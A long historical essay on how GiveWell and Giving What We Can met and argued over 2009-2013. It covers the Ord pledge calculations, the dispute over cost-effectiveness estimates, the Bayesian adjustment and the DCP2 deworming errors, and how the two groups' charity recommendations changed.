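# GiveWell, Giving What We Can and the Oxford effective altruists

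## How a New York charity evaluator and an Oxford pledge society met

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded the charity evaluator GiveWell in New York in 2007. Its staff research charities and publish recommendations for donors. Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in Oxford in November 2009, as a society whose members pledge at least 10% of their income to effective charities. Both groups pointed donors toward health and poverty programmes in poor countries, and both helped to form effective altruism, a movement of people who use evidence and reason to work out how to do the most good. MacAskill told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters*, that the movement formed when these two groups came together with LessWrong, an online community based mainly around San Francisco. The two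 groups were allies from early on, but they also argued, often in public, about how far donors should trust the numbers that both groups used.

### A guide for donors

Karnofsky has been looking for good giving opportunities since he and Hassenfeld started GiveWell, according to 80,000 Hours (2018), a careers-advice organisation that MacAskill co-founded. The pair began by promising $25,000 to the best charity they could find in each of five causes. They judged each cause separately because they expected donors to trust them more to compare charities with similar goals than to decide whether saving a child's life in Africa was worth more than improving a child's education in New York. Six months later, in an early GiveWell blog post, *When apples are better than oranges*, the writer said GiveWell would pay all five grants but wished that it did not have to.

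GiveWell still left the largest value judgements to its readers where it could. Its *Cost-effectiveness is in the eye of the beholder* gives the example of one donor who might consider saving a child's life for $200 a bargain, and another who might prefer to spend $450 on repairing a fistula, an injury that often follows obstructed childbirth. Because donors could differ in this way, the staff did not want to impose a single definition of value.

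By 2009 the founders had divided the work. Karnofsky read academic literature and talked to experts about whether aid works and which programmes and countries were best, while Hassenfeld examined the charities. Messages from Karnofsky and Hassenfeld (2009) and their colleagues to GiveWell's mailing list show how much of the effort went into individual organisations. When a donor gave GiveWell $250,000 for economic empowerment in sub-Saharan Africa, the staff started from a database that listed 333 microfinance institutions in the region. They contacted six, chosen largely for how openly they reported on their own work, and by December had spoken to three by phone. GiveWell assumed that its readers wanted to give and needed to know where, and it did not ask them for a pledge.

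### A pledge until retirement

Ord, a philosopher at Balliol College, Oxford, had previously been a computer scientist. In late-night arguments when he was an undergraduate, his friends often asked why, if he believed what he said about ethics, he didn't give all his money to people starving in Africa. They meant to show that his views led to an absurd conclusion, but he gradually came to think it was a sensible suggestion.

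Ord told the story in a written introduction to Giving What We Can, months before the launch. Arepo (2009), a member of the web forum Felicifia, reposted it there in April in *An even more ambitious pledge*. Ord had come across the Fred Hollows Foundation, a charity that claimed to cure cataract blindness for £10 a person, and he checked the claim against its annual reports. The foundation had received about £24 million, adjusted for inflation, by the time it cured its millionth patient, an average of £24 per cure. Ord thought this figure was conservative because some of the money had gone into setting up factories and clinics, and he was inclined to believe that one more cure would cost about £10.

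Then he looked up academic salaries and found that he could expect to average about £40,000 a year from the age of 30 to 65. If he lived on £10,000 and gave away £29,000 (the rest went in tax), he would give £1,015,000 over his career. At £24 per cure, that would cure 42,000 people. He weighed this against more holidays, an iPhone and some expensive restaurants, and wrote that there was "not much to think about."

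Arepo warned in 2012 against trusting these numbers too much, since treating a patient when everything is already in place costs less than organising the whole operation. This concern applies more to the £10 claim than to the £24 average, which Ord calculated from everything the foundation had received.

The draft pledge followed from the arithmetic. Members would recognise a moral obligation to use part of their income to do good in the developing world, and would promise to give at least a tenth of their earnings until retirement to the organisations that could best use it to fight poverty. They would give directly to those organisations, and the society asked for none of the money. Ord chose 10% because it was a round figure with a long history, large enough to matter and small enough for nearly anyone to afford. He also thought a pledge made giving easier, because someone who had already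 set aside a tenth would only have to ask whether they could afford a dinner out from the rest of their budget, not whether it was justified.

Young, Ord's wife, was a physician in training. MacAskill, a younger philosopher, had studied at Cambridge and took his doctorate in moral philosophy at Oxford. He met Ord in a graveyard in 2009, as Wiblin and Harris record. He had already accepted the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries have a duty to give much of their income to the organisations that do the most good. According to Giving What We Can, Singer and the development economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster were among the 23 people who had joined by the launch.

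Within a year, Giving What We Can had 64 members and $21 million in pledged donations, by its own count. That is about $330,000 per member, nearly all of which they expected to give over the following decades. The founders did not foresee a large organisation. Ord once suggested that they might some day have a part-time secretary, and MacAskill recalled in a 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours that he had thought this would never be worth it.

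### The units both groups used

Ord's £24 per cure is a cost-effectiveness estimate, a figure for how much good a programme does per unit of money. A donor can use it to compare two eye charities, but needs a common unit to compare an eye charity with a tuberculosis clinic. The usual unit is the disability-adjusted life-year (DALY), which is one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death.

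In the simplest version, someone who dies ten years early loses ten DALYs. For illness, analysts multiply the years of sickness by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. In a March 2010 GiveWell blog post, *Cost-effectiveness estimates*, Karnofsky put the weight for schistosomiasis, a parasitic worm infection, at 0.006. At that weight, a programme would have to prevent about 167 years of infection, across any number of people, to avert one DALY. A small change in such a weight can greatly change a programme's ranking.

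Both groups took figures from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries* (DCP2), a large report that ranked health programmes by cost per DALY averted. Ord's introduction used a related unit, the quality-adjusted life-year, which measures healthy years gained. He wrote that gaining one such year cost $23,000 through hepatitis B vaccination and $4 through a second opportunity for measles vaccination, a ratio of more than 5,000 to one.

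Estimates like these are uncertain, so donors also need a way to compare gambles. The expected value of an action is the average of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. MacAskill's example, in the interview with Wiblin and Harris, is a beer that is 99% likely to be delicious and 1% likely to be poisoned. If the pleasure is worth 1 and death is worth minus 1,000, the expected value of drinking it is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 1,000, or about minus 9, so it is better not to drink it. By the same calculation, an action that will probably fail can have a higher expected value than a safe one if its possible gain is large enough.

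Giving What We Can needed such figures to show people how much they could achieve by giving and to tell them where to give, so its work overlapped with GiveWell's from the beginning. Ord planned to assess charities at three increasing levels of certainty: a table of what they claimed, an analysis of their public records, and conversations with their staff, perhaps with field visits. He thought this research might have a larger effect than the pledge.

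### First contacts

It is unclear when the founders of the two groups first met or spoke, but the groups had readers in common before Giving What We Can launched. In *Evaluating Sight Savers International*, a July 2009 post, Arepo (2009) compared a trachoma charity with Fred Hollows, which the post called Ord's top charity, and looked for a review of it on GiveWell's site, but there was none.

Nick Beckstead, a doctoral student in philosophy at Rutgers University who later became a trustee of Giving What We Can, had been following GiveWell for longer than that. He introduced himself to GiveWell's mailing list in January 2010. In *Giving Now vs Giving Later*, Beckstead (2010) wrote that he had been on the list for about a year and a half and was excited by GiveWell's research. He asked whether a donor should give immediately or invest the money and give later. His hunch was to wait two to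 five years, partly because evaluators might find better charities in the meantime. Karnofsky replied that there were good arguments for giving now and for waiting a few years, but none for waiting longer. Beckstead mentioned a conversation with Hassenfeld, and Karnofsky mentioned an off-list exchange with Beckstead, so Beckstead knew both of GiveWell's founders at least slightly by then.

The first dated exchange between the two groups themselves took place that year on GiveWell's blog. In a March post, Karnofsky described Giving What We Can as "a group that promotes both more generous and more intelligent giving." He then questioned the cost per DALY of deworming schoolchildren, a figure that seemed to be the main reason for the group's top recommendation. One version of that figure came from a trial in Kenya by Kremer and a colleague. MacAskill answered with a long comment on 18 August,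 signed Will Crouch, his name at the time. Karnofsky replied nine days later and disclosed that he had also asked Ord for some data.

MacAskill then proposed that they discuss the technical points by phone, because few people would read long posts on an old thread. Before leaving the thread, he listed four points on which the groups agreed and four on which they disagreed, and reminded other readers that both groups shared a view of what charitable giving was for. Karnofsky accepted the list as accurate but incomplete, and added to it.

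### The two groups in 2013

Three years later the groups were still in touch and very unequal in size. On 19 June 2013 Hassenfeld and Timothy Telleen-Lawton, a GiveWell research analyst, had a call with Michelle Hutchinson, Giving What We Can's executive director, and Robert Wiblin, its research director. GiveWell's notes, *A conversation with Giving What We Can on June 19, 2013* (2013), list 1.5 full-time staff at Giving What We Can. That figure was too high, because Hutchinson worked half-time while finishing a doctorate and Wiblin spent a fifth of his week on 80,000 Hours. The organisation's budget was about £11,000 a month. Its trustees, Ord, MacAskill and Beckstead, gave formal guidance once a quarter.

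The society's top priority was to gain members. About 100 people had joined in each of the previous two years, mostly through university chapters such as those at Oxford and Princeton, and the staff had hoped for more. In its annual surveys, 90% of respondents said they were keeping the pledge, though not all gave to the charities the society recommended. Members who had lapsed may well have been less likely to answer, so the true rate could be lower.

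Hutchinson and Wiblin were also weighing how much research to do. They wanted to offer better recommendations, including to donors who had already settled on a cause such as AIDS or microfinance. They could also use research to help with recruitment, by learning which presentations persuaded people to join, and they believed members found a research organisation more credible.

GiveWell, which moved to San Francisco that year, tracked $17.36 million in donations to its top charities in 2013. Its staff published the total in a series of blog posts that begins with *Against Malaria Foundation finalizes distribution agreement for ~676,000 nets*. That money went to charities, while the Oxford group's £11,000 a month paid for running its office, so the money GiveWell raised for itself is a fairer comparison. Individual donors alone gave it $1.36 million in unrestricted funds in 2013, more than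 six times the Oxford group's annual budget at the exchange rate of the time.

According to the same posts, GiveWell's staff asked larger donors how GiveWell had changed their giving, and the most common answer was that they would otherwise have given a similar amount to another international charity. This suggests that GiveWell mainly influenced where those donors gave rather than how much, whereas Giving What We Can existed to get people to give more.

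### Whether the duty to give needs a price per life

GiveWell did take a position on how much people should give, in a post Karnofsky wrote earlier that June, *The moral case for giving doesn’t rely on questionable quantitative estimates*. A talk by Singer and a newspaper article about people who take high-paying jobs in order to donate had set off a public argument, and the journalist Felix Salmon had attacked the underlying claim that a known sum of money saves a life. Karnofsky granted that such objections had serious merit and noted that GiveWell had produced much of the material behind them, but he thought they missed the point.

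Karnofsky's alternative starts from inequality. Of $1,000 given to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to very poor people, about $900 reaches the recipients. They live on roughly 65 cents a day each, or about $950 a year for a family of four, so the gift could nearly double a family's annual consumption. The money does more for them than for the donor, and one can see this without knowing how many lives it saves, if any. Karnofsky feared that by relying on cost-per-life figures, Singer and his advocates gave people an excuse to attack the figures and avoid the question of how generous to be.

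Some of GiveWell's readers were unconvinced. Jonah Sinick, a former GiveWell research analyst, replied that the force of Singer's argument comes from the ratio of benefit to cost. Ruining a pair of shoes to save a drowning child is an easy choice, but Sinick reckoned that the real opportunities were at least ten times worse. Another commenter calculated that GiveWell's figure of about $2,300 per life came to 343 hours of work at the American minimum wage, and said that the difference between one week's labour and two months' mattered to him. A third, Vipul Naik, said he had become considerably less keen to donate as GiveWell raised its cost estimates. Karnofsky answered that the estimates had never been precise to within a factor of five or ten, and that the case for giving generously did not depend on such precision.

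I think most readers of Ord's introduction would have to concede that Karnofsky is right about the general duty, because Ord's own argument is loose in the same way.

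## The dispute over estimates of good done per dollar

A donor choosing between a deworming charity and a tuberculosis charity needs some way to compare them, even if the duty to give doesn't depend on knowing the cost of saving a life. MacAskill and Karnofsky argued about how to make such comparisons in the comments under two GiveWell blog posts in 2010, and Ord, Beckstead and several outsiders joined in 2011.

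### Choosing the cause first

In a comment on GiveWell's March 2010 post, MacAskill argued that a donor does better to find the right cause and accept an average charity than to look for an outstanding charity in a mediocre cause. He used "cause" to mean a type of programme, such as deworming or condom distribution. He thought that the best health causes in poor countries achieved about 10,000 times as much per dollar as the worst, while charities working on the same cause differed by about tenfold.

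Ord (2013) made the same case to an audience at Google in *Taking Charity Seriously*. He used DCP2 figures to compare treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, an illness of late-stage AIDS, with other health programmes. On these figures, antiretroviral drugs were more effective than the sarcoma treatment, condom distribution was much more effective than the drugs, and malaria nets were about a thousand times as effective as the sarcoma treatment. Ord argued that a charity 20% better than any other at its speciality could achieve far more by doing an average job of something ten times as effective. He granted that the health units could be wrong by a factor of two, but thought this tolerable when the options differed so much.

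On this view, a donor can recommend a charity without knowing much about it. GiveWell had complained in *Neglected tropical disease charities* (2010) that Deworm the World, one of the Oxford group's two top charities, published almost nothing about its work. MacAskill replied that the charity spent about 74% of its money on technical assistance and on expanding deworming in Kenya and India. Even if it wasted the rest, the cost would be $4.6 per DALY (DCP2's $3.4 divided by 0.74), still slightly better than DCP2's most optimistic figure for tuberculosis treatment. He concluded that donors did not need to know what the other 26% achieved.

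He also thought that errors in the estimates mattered less than they seemed. If DCP2 made every programme look twice as good as it was, the ranking would stay the same. He argued that uncertainty that ran equally in both directions should not deter a donor who cared only about the average result, and he thought the uncertainty about deworming was lopsided in the programme's favour. He supposed a 10% chance that deworming was 1/20th as good as the estimate and a 1% chance that it was 20 times as good, and wrote that its expected value would be twice the estimate. This is a mistake. If the estimate is right in the remaining 89% of cases, the expected value is 0.10 × 0.05 + 0.01 × 20 + 0.89 × 1, or about 1.1 times the estimate, so the possible upside outweighs the downside only slightly.

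### Badly run charities and noisy estimates

Karnofsky disputed both of MacAskill's ranges. A badly run charity can achieve nothing, or do harm, so there is no limit to how many times better a good one can be. The deworming charities worked largely through governments. Karnofsky guessed that a government that nobody held to account would waste 20% to 80% of the money, and that an average attempt to hand a programme over to a government had a 90% chance of failing. He also pointed out that researchers usually base cost-effectiveness estimates on closely watched, successful projects. MacAskill had said he assumed charities were average at their work, but by using these estimates he was in effect assuming they were as good as the projects studied.

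Part of the apparent range of estimates might come from bad measurement. Karnofsky called the gap between an estimate and the truth "estimate error" and guessed that it accounted for about as much of the variation as real differences did.

He illustrated the problem with two men's heights. Men average 69 inches, with a standard deviation of 3, so nearly all of them are between 60 and 78 inches tall. Suppose a very unreliable measurement puts Alan at 100 inches and Bob at 20, and someone offers a bet on whether half of Alan's true height is greater than all of Bob's. Taken at face value, the measurements make Alan the better bet, since half of his height would be 50 inches and all of Bob's would be 20. Karnofsky would bet on Bob, because half of any man's height is almost certainly less than the whole of another's. In the same way, a charity that wastes nothing could be a better bet than one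 that wastes half its money, even if the second charity's programme has a noisy estimate five times as high.

The example works because everyone knows roughly how tall men are. Nobody has nearly as clear an idea of how much good charities do, and this caused most of the later disagreement.

Karnofsky also insisted on evidence from the charities themselves because of the incentives this would create. If many donors followed GiveWell, charities would gain by evaluating their work and publishing the results. If those donors followed Giving What We Can instead, charities would gain by classifying themselves under the highest-ranked programmes, perhaps by offering "technical assistance" of doubtful quality, and would have little reason to show what they had achieved. This argument is stronger for an evaluator with many followers than for a single donor, whose gift will rarely change how a charity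 behaves.

MacAskill warned against preferring facts that were certain but hardly relevant, such as whether a charity answered emails or what its website looked like. Karnofsky called this misleading, because GiveWell was asking whether a charity would disclose real information about its results. MacAskill said he had meant no offence and was arguing only that a donor should not reject a charity for its silence alone. He also thought that more research on causes would be more useful than more research on charities. Karnofsky disagreed, because he thought researchers had already studied causes at length and knew practically nothing about charities.

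### The Bayesian adjustment

After this exchange, GiveWell asked Dario Amodei, a donor who had written a guest post for its blog about his 2009 giving, to work out the mathematics. Karnofsky presented the result in *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), using MacAskill's 74% calculation as his first example of the mistake.

He began by observing that few people would rank a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars above one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. BeerAdvocate, a site that ranks beers, accounted for the number of reviews by adding ten imaginary ones to each beer's total, all at the site's average score of 3.66. Under that rule, a beer with three five-star reviews scores 3.97, and a beer with 200 reviews averaging 4.75 scores 4.70.

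A charity has no reviews to count, so Amodei used two bell curves. The first is the donor's prior, with mean m and standard deviation p. The second is centred on the new estimate, e, and its standard deviation, s, is the likely size of the estimate's error. Bayes' rule multiplies the two curves together, which gives a third bell curve. Its peak is the value x at which (x − m)/p² + (x − e)/s² = 0, and solving for x gives:

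x = (m/p² + e/s²) ÷ (1/p² + 1/s²)

This is an average of the prior mean and the estimate, each weighted by the inverse of its variance (the square of its standard deviation), so a less reliable figure counts for less.

Karnofsky's examples use a prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an estimate of 10, so the formula reduces to 10 ÷ (1 + s²), where s is the standard deviation of the estimate's error. The donor should expect 8 if s is 0.5, 5 if it is 1, and about 0.1 if it is 10. The error is symmetrical in all three cases, yet the expected value falls by a factor of about 80 from the first to the last. MacAskill was therefore wrong that symmetrical uncertainty makes no difference to a donor who cares only about the average result.

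In 2010 Karnofsky reckoned that, if error and real differences contributed equally to the variation in estimates, a twofold difference between two charities could outweigh a fivefold difference between the estimates for their programmes. This can be checked by applying the formula to the logarithms of the estimates, because the estimates vary by multiples. Equal variances halve the gap between the logarithms, which reduces a fivefold difference to one of about 2.2. A twofold difference between the charities nearly cancels that but does not outweigh it.

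That November, in GiveWell's *Maximizing cost-effectiveness via critical inquiry*, Karnofsky argued that a donor can reduce the error by checking a charity in several unrelated ways. A single estimate of 10 with an error of 10 is adjusted to about 0.1, but ten independent estimates that agree raise the adjusted figure to 0.9, and a hundred raise it to 5. Karnofsky concluded that where information is poor, donors should try to improve it before comparing estimates. He likened GiveWell's work to investigative journalism.

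The result depends heavily on the prior. Commenting on the November post, Carl Shulman objected that no evidence could convince a donor with a bell-curve prior that one charity was 100 times as good as another near the top of the range. Yet smallpox vaccination and the Green Revolution, which raised crop yields in poor countries, seem to have been about that good. Karnofsky agreed that a plain bell curve does not fit lives saved, but defended a log-normal prior, in which the logarithms of the values follow a bell curve. Ord thought even this assigned too low a probability to extreme successes and zero to programmes that do harm.

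Karnofsky did not give a figure for his own prior, so readers could not check how large his discount was. He thought his intuition drew on more information than he could write down, and that leaving this information out would make him less accurate. He acknowledged that people can use intuition as an excuse to believe what they like.

### Whether the Oxford group already adjusted

Ord replied the next day that he agreed with the principle, by which someone who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on a second. He wrote that Giving What We Can had been adjusting its estimates informally since before its launch, moving them toward the average for each kind of programme, and further when the evidence was weak. For more than a year, he said, it had been meaning to work out a formula much like Amodei's.

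Karnofsky was not convinced. Giving What We Can had stated that the best deworming charities were about 100 times as effective as typical health programmes in poor countries. Its ranking of charities seemed to follow DCP2's ranking of programmes exactly, and it had published nothing about how wrong DCP2 might be. Ord answered that his group quoted the raw figures because it had no others, and that people tend to dislike adjusted figures because these depend on someone's subjective prior. He agreed that the group based its recommendations mainly on DCP2.

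MacAskill's 2010 list of agreed points gives Ord some support, because one of the points is that the highest estimates will probably be too high. But private adjustments did not help donors who read only the raw figures on the group's website.

David Barry, a reader with no connection to either group, tried to quantify the disagreement. He took $100 per life saved as DCP2's figure for schistosomiasis treatment and assumed that only the best 5% of charities did this well, putting the treatment about 1.65 standard deviations above the typical charity. He understood GiveWell to believe that the middle 95% of charities differed in cost-effectiveness by up to four orders of magnitude. In that case, one standard deviation is a factor of ten, and the typical charity spends about $4,500 to save a life. If the range is only one order of magnitude, as he took Giving What We Can to believe, the typical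 charity spends about $260.

Four days later Barry noted that he should also have applied a Bayesian adjustment to the $100 itself. Neither result is therefore a good estimate of what either group would have expected. Still, a single assumption about how much charities differ had changed his answer 17-fold. After more discussion with Karnofsky, Barry wrote that he was more persuaded that GiveWell's approach gave better results.

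### The errors in DCP2

During these months GiveWell was also checking DCP2's figure of $3.41 per DALY for treating soil-transmitted worms. Its staff corresponded with six scholars before obtaining the spreadsheet behind the figure. GiveWell's *Errors in DCP2 cost-effectiveness estimate for deworming*, published in September 2011, reported five errors in the spreadsheet.

Nearly all the benefit in the spreadsheet came from preventing one symptom, a cognitive impairment caused by roundworm. The calculation assumed that about 22% of Latin American children aged 5 to 14 had this symptom, and that it was almost half as bad as being dead. If this were true, these children would lose 11.2 million DALYs a year to it. The official estimate for all roundworm symptoms in the same group was 31,000 DALYs.

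Three of the errors explained the discrepancy. The spreadsheet's creator had counted every child at risk of the impairment as having it, although only about 5% did, and had applied a figure for a million children to a group of 208,530. Two entries in the published tables of disability weights were also swapped, which gave the impairment a weight of 0.463 instead of 0.024. Correcting these three errors raised the cost to $515 per DALY, and correcting two more, about whipworm, lowered it to $326.43. Separately, a misplaced decimal point had changed the cost of treating schistosomiasis from $336–$692 to $3.36–$6.92.

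GiveWell thought the corrected figure understated deworming's cost-effectiveness, partly because DCP2 had left out long-term effects. Its own best estimate was $30 to $80 per DALY, about 9 to 23 times the original estimate. GiveWell included itself in its list of organisations that had cited the DCP2 figures.

The discovery invalidated MacAskill's 74% calculation, which allowed for the charity wasting a quarter of its money but started from a figure that was wrong by a factor of about 100. Dividing the corrected figure by 0.74 gives $441 per DALY instead of $4.6, and even GiveWell's own estimate gives $41 to $108.

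MacAskill called the research extremely valuable. He admitted that he had been wrong to treat DCP2 as the authoritative source, and that two years earlier he would have thought such errors very unlikely. But he did not accept that one bad source was a reason to rely less on cost-effectiveness estimates in general. He argued that if simple checks could improve an estimate so much, donors should fund more of this research and charity evaluators should spend more time on it.

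He also worried that GiveWell looked harder for evidence against a programme than for evidence in its favour. Karnofsky asked what made him think so, and a colleague replied that they had found errors in both directions. In the November post, Karnofsky accepted that GiveWell was deliberately critical. He defended this by saying that GiveWell mostly investigated charities with high estimates, so it most needed to know whether their claims would hold up when checked.

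Beckstead had previously been about 97% confident that simple mistakes had not put another highly rated DCP2 estimate out by a factor of 100, and about 90% confident that they had not put it out by a factor of ten. He lowered these figures to 90% and 70%. He still thought the estimates reliable enough to be an important tool, but said he would try to obtain or reproduce the calculations before recommending anything.

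Karnofsky's colleague pointed out that more than 97% of DCP2's estimates lay within a factor of 100 of the average, and 69% within a factor of ten. On Beckstead's own numbers, all the programmes could be equally cost-effective, and all the differences between their estimates could be mistakes. This was a good reply but not a conclusive one, because Beckstead's numbers are also consistent with 70% of the calculations containing no mistakes, in which case donors could still learn a lot from the ranking.

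Giving What We Can's *Neglected Tropical Diseases* (2012) replaced the group's launch estimate of about $5 per DALY with about $170, converted from a newer GiveWell estimate of $5,000 per life saved. The author expected the true cost to be lower, because the deworming charities handed their programmes over to governments. If a charity's two years of work in a country led the government to start its own programme 20 years earlier, each year of the charity's work would produce ten years of treatment. The author thought a multiplier of ten was probably unrealistic and five was plausible, but had no data for either. Karnofsky had warned against guesses like this one, but the author pointed out that leaving out the multiplier amounts to assuming that it is one.

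Ord later joined the panel that advised the editors of the next edition, according to Giving What We Can's *Toby Ord and DCP3*.

### Regressive or pessimistic

MacAskill complained in 2010 that GiveWell assumed charities were bad at their work until they proved otherwise. Wiblin made much the same point to Karnofsky three years later, in Giving What We Can's *A Conversation with Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of GiveWell* (2013). Karnofsky answered that GiveWell's attitude was "regressive", not "pessimistic". A pessimist assumes that a charity does no good until someone proves that it does. Karnofsky thought that most charities did good work, but when one seemed far better or far worse than average, he expected the truth to be closer to the average.

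Wiblin asked for evidence, and Karnofsky listed claims that had become less impressive when GiveWell examined them. One was the low price per cure claimed by the Fred Hollows Foundation, the charity that had prompted Ord's own calculations. Another was a foundation's claim that the charity Mothers2Mothers served 20% of eligible mothers in sub-Saharan Africa, which national data contradicted.

These cases support discounting impressive claims, but they do not distinguish between the two attitudes, because a pessimist would also have expected the claims to shrink. To tell the attitudes apart, GiveWell would have had to investigate charities that looked unusually bad and see whether they were better than they seemed, which it had little reason to do. Karnofsky had also written in 2011 that his prior for charity was "generally skeptical", so the distinction is less clear than he suggested to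 Wiblin.

GiveWell has since moved its discounts inside the calculation. *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* (December 2023) explains that GiveWell's staff adjust individual inputs by judgement and do not apply a formula like Amodei's to the final figure. For deworming, they cut the measured effect of childhood treatment on adult income by 87%, because no other study had replicated it and it seemed implausibly large. In 2011 GiveWell had expected cost-effectiveness estimates to play a relatively small part in choosing between its top charities. By 2023 its staff considered them the most important factor, though not the only one, in comparing programmes.

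## Which charities the two groups recommended, and why the lists differed

In 2010 GiveWell's first choice was VillageReach, which helps get vaccines and medical supplies to rural clinics. Giving What We Can preferred two deworming charities, the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) and Deworm the World. By December 2013 GiveWell also recommended both, but the two groups now disagreed about a different charity.

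### The lists from 2007 to 2013

Hassenfeld described GiveWell's early choices to Wiblin in Giving What We Can's *Interview with GiveWell* (2013). In its first full-time round, which began in 2007, GiveWell relied on explicit cost-effectiveness calculations and recommended Population Services International and Partners in Health. In 2009 it chose VillageReach and the Stop TB Partnership. It later withdrew support for Stop TB because the staff had assumed the partnership needed the money for basic tuberculosis drugs, and it turned out not to.

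VillageReach lost its place partly because GiveWell had raised so much for it. The economics blog Marginal Revolution (2011) quoted GiveWell's explanation that VillageReach had received over $2 million through the recommendation and did not need more in the short term. Hassenfeld later said that VillageReach's programme also had weaker evidence behind it than its successors' programmes, which several randomised trials supported.

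GiveWell named those successors in November 2011: the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF), which pays for insecticide-treated bed nets, and SCI. *New GiveWell Top Charities*, a blog post by jefftk (2011), reports that GiveWell put the cost at $5 per additional net and $0.68 per child dewormed. GiveWell's case for deworming was about twice as long as its case for nets because the benefits of deworming were much harder to measure.

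Only 17 months earlier, GiveWell had declined to recommend SCI. The charity had refused to share a budget for each programme, and when GiveWell's staff asked about results, it suggested that they search PubMed, a database of medical papers. They found serious evidence there that past projects had worked, but still could not tell what a new donation would pay for. Deworm the World did not answer two emails. Communication improved in 2013, when the charity's leadership changed, and it joined the list that year. AMF came off the list at the same time because it had about $12 million not yet committed to any distribution.

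| Date | GiveWell's top charities | Giving What We Can's |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | VillageReach first | SCI and Deworm the World first |
| November 2011 | AMF, SCI | SCI and Deworm the World still recommended |
| November 2012 | AMF, GiveDirectly, SCI, in that order | SCI and Deworm the World still recommended |
| December 2013 | GiveDirectly, SCI, Deworm the World, unranked | SCI and Deworm the World still recommended |
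| August 2022 | AMF, Malaria Consortium, Helen Keller International, New Incentives | Adopted from GiveWell |

### Why the lists converged

Giving What We Can had put deworming first largely because of DCP2's estimate of $3.41 per DALY, which was far too low. Yet two of GiveWell's three choices in 2013 had been Giving What We Can's favourites in 2010. Commenting on GiveWell's December list (GiveWell 2013), Sinick asked how such different methods had produced some of the same charities. He also wondered how much GiveWell's long investigations added.

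Karnofsky replied that the groups had few charities to choose from. Both wanted charities that focused on programmes with measurable results, which mostly meant global health. Many of the programmes in DCP2 run inside ordinary health services, so few charities specialise in them. Information from GiveWell had also led Giving What We Can to remove some charities from its list. Karnofsky believed that the 2010 list had included AMF, the Global Alliance for Improved Nutrition and Stop TB, and that Giving What We Can had later dropped the last two.

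Deworming also had two advantages that neither group had properly appreciated in 2010. It was the simplest health programme GiveWell knew of, so a charity could more easily show that it was doing the work. Important evidence for it had appeared only in 2007 and 2011, and other donors had not yet paid for all the treatment needed. Karnofsky thought the match was largely a coincidence, and that Giving What We Can would not have chosen these charities without the errors in DCP2.

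The Oxford recommendation may have helped SCI get onto GiveWell's list. Karnofsky suspected that SCI became more willing to answer GiveWell's questions after it saw what a recommendation was worth. He also conceded that a quick check for reputable organisations might save a lot of time, though Stop TB, which both groups had recommended, showed the risk of relying on one. He thought the Oxford group had expected too much from cost-effectiveness estimates, and that GiveWell had read too much into a charity's willingness to be investigated.

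By 2013 the two lists were no longer independent evidence for the same charities. Giving What We Can again took its deworming figure from GiveWell, this time converting an estimate of about $1,600 to $4,500 for the equivalent of a life saved into roughly $50 to $150 per DALY. Its researchers also wrote *Charity update II*, on SCI, to complement GiveWell's longer report.

MacAskill counted donations to either group's top recommended development charities when he estimated Giving What We Can's influence. He calculated that it had moved $1.7 million to these charities by March 2012, using volunteer time worth about $170,000. After adjusting for money that members would have given anyway and for other factors, he estimated the return so far at $8 per dollar of volunteer time. GiveWell moved more than $9.5 million in 2012 alone, according to Shulman's blog, Reflective Disequilibrium (2013).

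### Cash ahead of deworming

In November 2012, GiveWell's *Our top charities for the 2012 giving season* (2012) ranked GiveDirectly, which gives cash without conditions, second, behind AMF and ahead of SCI. It suggested that donors give 70% to AMF, 20% to GiveDirectly and 10% to SCI.

The staff guessed that nets and deworming did more good per dollar than cash, but they had more confidence in GiveDirectly as an organisation than in SCI. They also thought GiveDirectly's example might change how other charities worked. Studies showed that cash led people to consume more, especially food, and suggested that recipients might earn around 20% a year on what they invested.

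GiveWell thought that donors who wanted to do as much good as possible should normally give everything to the best option, rather than split their donations to reduce risk. But its followers together gave millions of dollars, enough to make several charities willing to share information. GiveWell therefore asked donors who also wanted to help it to divide their own gifts the way they would want the whole group's money divided. One employee thought that the first million dollars to GiveDirectly might be the best use of money on the list, and that AMF would be better after that.

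MacAskill responded at the end of November with two blog posts, giving his own views and not the society's. He thought cash was a good standard for judging other charities, and that doing worse than cash would be an indictment. But he gave several reasons to expect the best health programmes to do better:

- People spend money mainly on their own households, while some purchases also help others. Treating one person for an infectious disease protects the neighbours, and parents may spend less on a child's health than would be best for the child and the country.
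- A mass programme could supply deworming drugs for about $0.50 per treatment, a price that a rural family could not get on its own.
- Very poor people often lack reliable medical information. They may not know what deworming drugs do, or how a treated net differs from an untreated one.
- People under stress may struggle to save, so they may give their own future less weight than a donor would.

He also found the evidence thin. GiveWell relied on what recipients reported about their spending, and most research on cash had studied regular income support, whereas GiveDirectly made large transfers of wealth. Only about 450 of the roughly 8,000 words in GiveWell's review discussed what a donor got for a dollar.

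His second post criticised GiveWell in general, though he wrote that many of the criticisms also applied to Giving What We Can. He said GiveWell had not defined "good". Many people think an infant's death is a smaller loss than a young adult's, and accepting this could make AMF several times less cost-effective relative to SCI. GiveWell had also not addressed whether to favour fast-growing countries, where gains in productivity might compound but future recipients would be richer. MacAskill suggested paying two leading development economists to review its work independently.

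He also asked why rich foundations had not already given the top charities all the money they could use. Good Ventures, the foundation co-founded by Facebook's Dustin Moskovitz, took advice from GiveWell and could easily have given that much. If it was waiting for something better, perhaps individual donors should wait too.

### GiveWell's reply

GiveWell's *More on the ranking of our top charities* (20 December 2012) admitted to a source of confusion. Staff had selected the three charities using their usual criteria, but had ranked them by where they would give their own money. The ranking therefore took account of "giving to learn", which meant funding a charity partly to gain access to it and find out what happened next.

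GiveWell still thought deworming was more directly cost-effective than cash transfers. But it could see what GiveDirectly would do with more money and could check later whether it had done so. SCI used extra donations to fill gaps in programmes that larger funders paid for and to try to start new ones. GiveWell had little evidence of how well it did either. GiveWell told donors who wanted only to do the most direct good to give everything to AMF.

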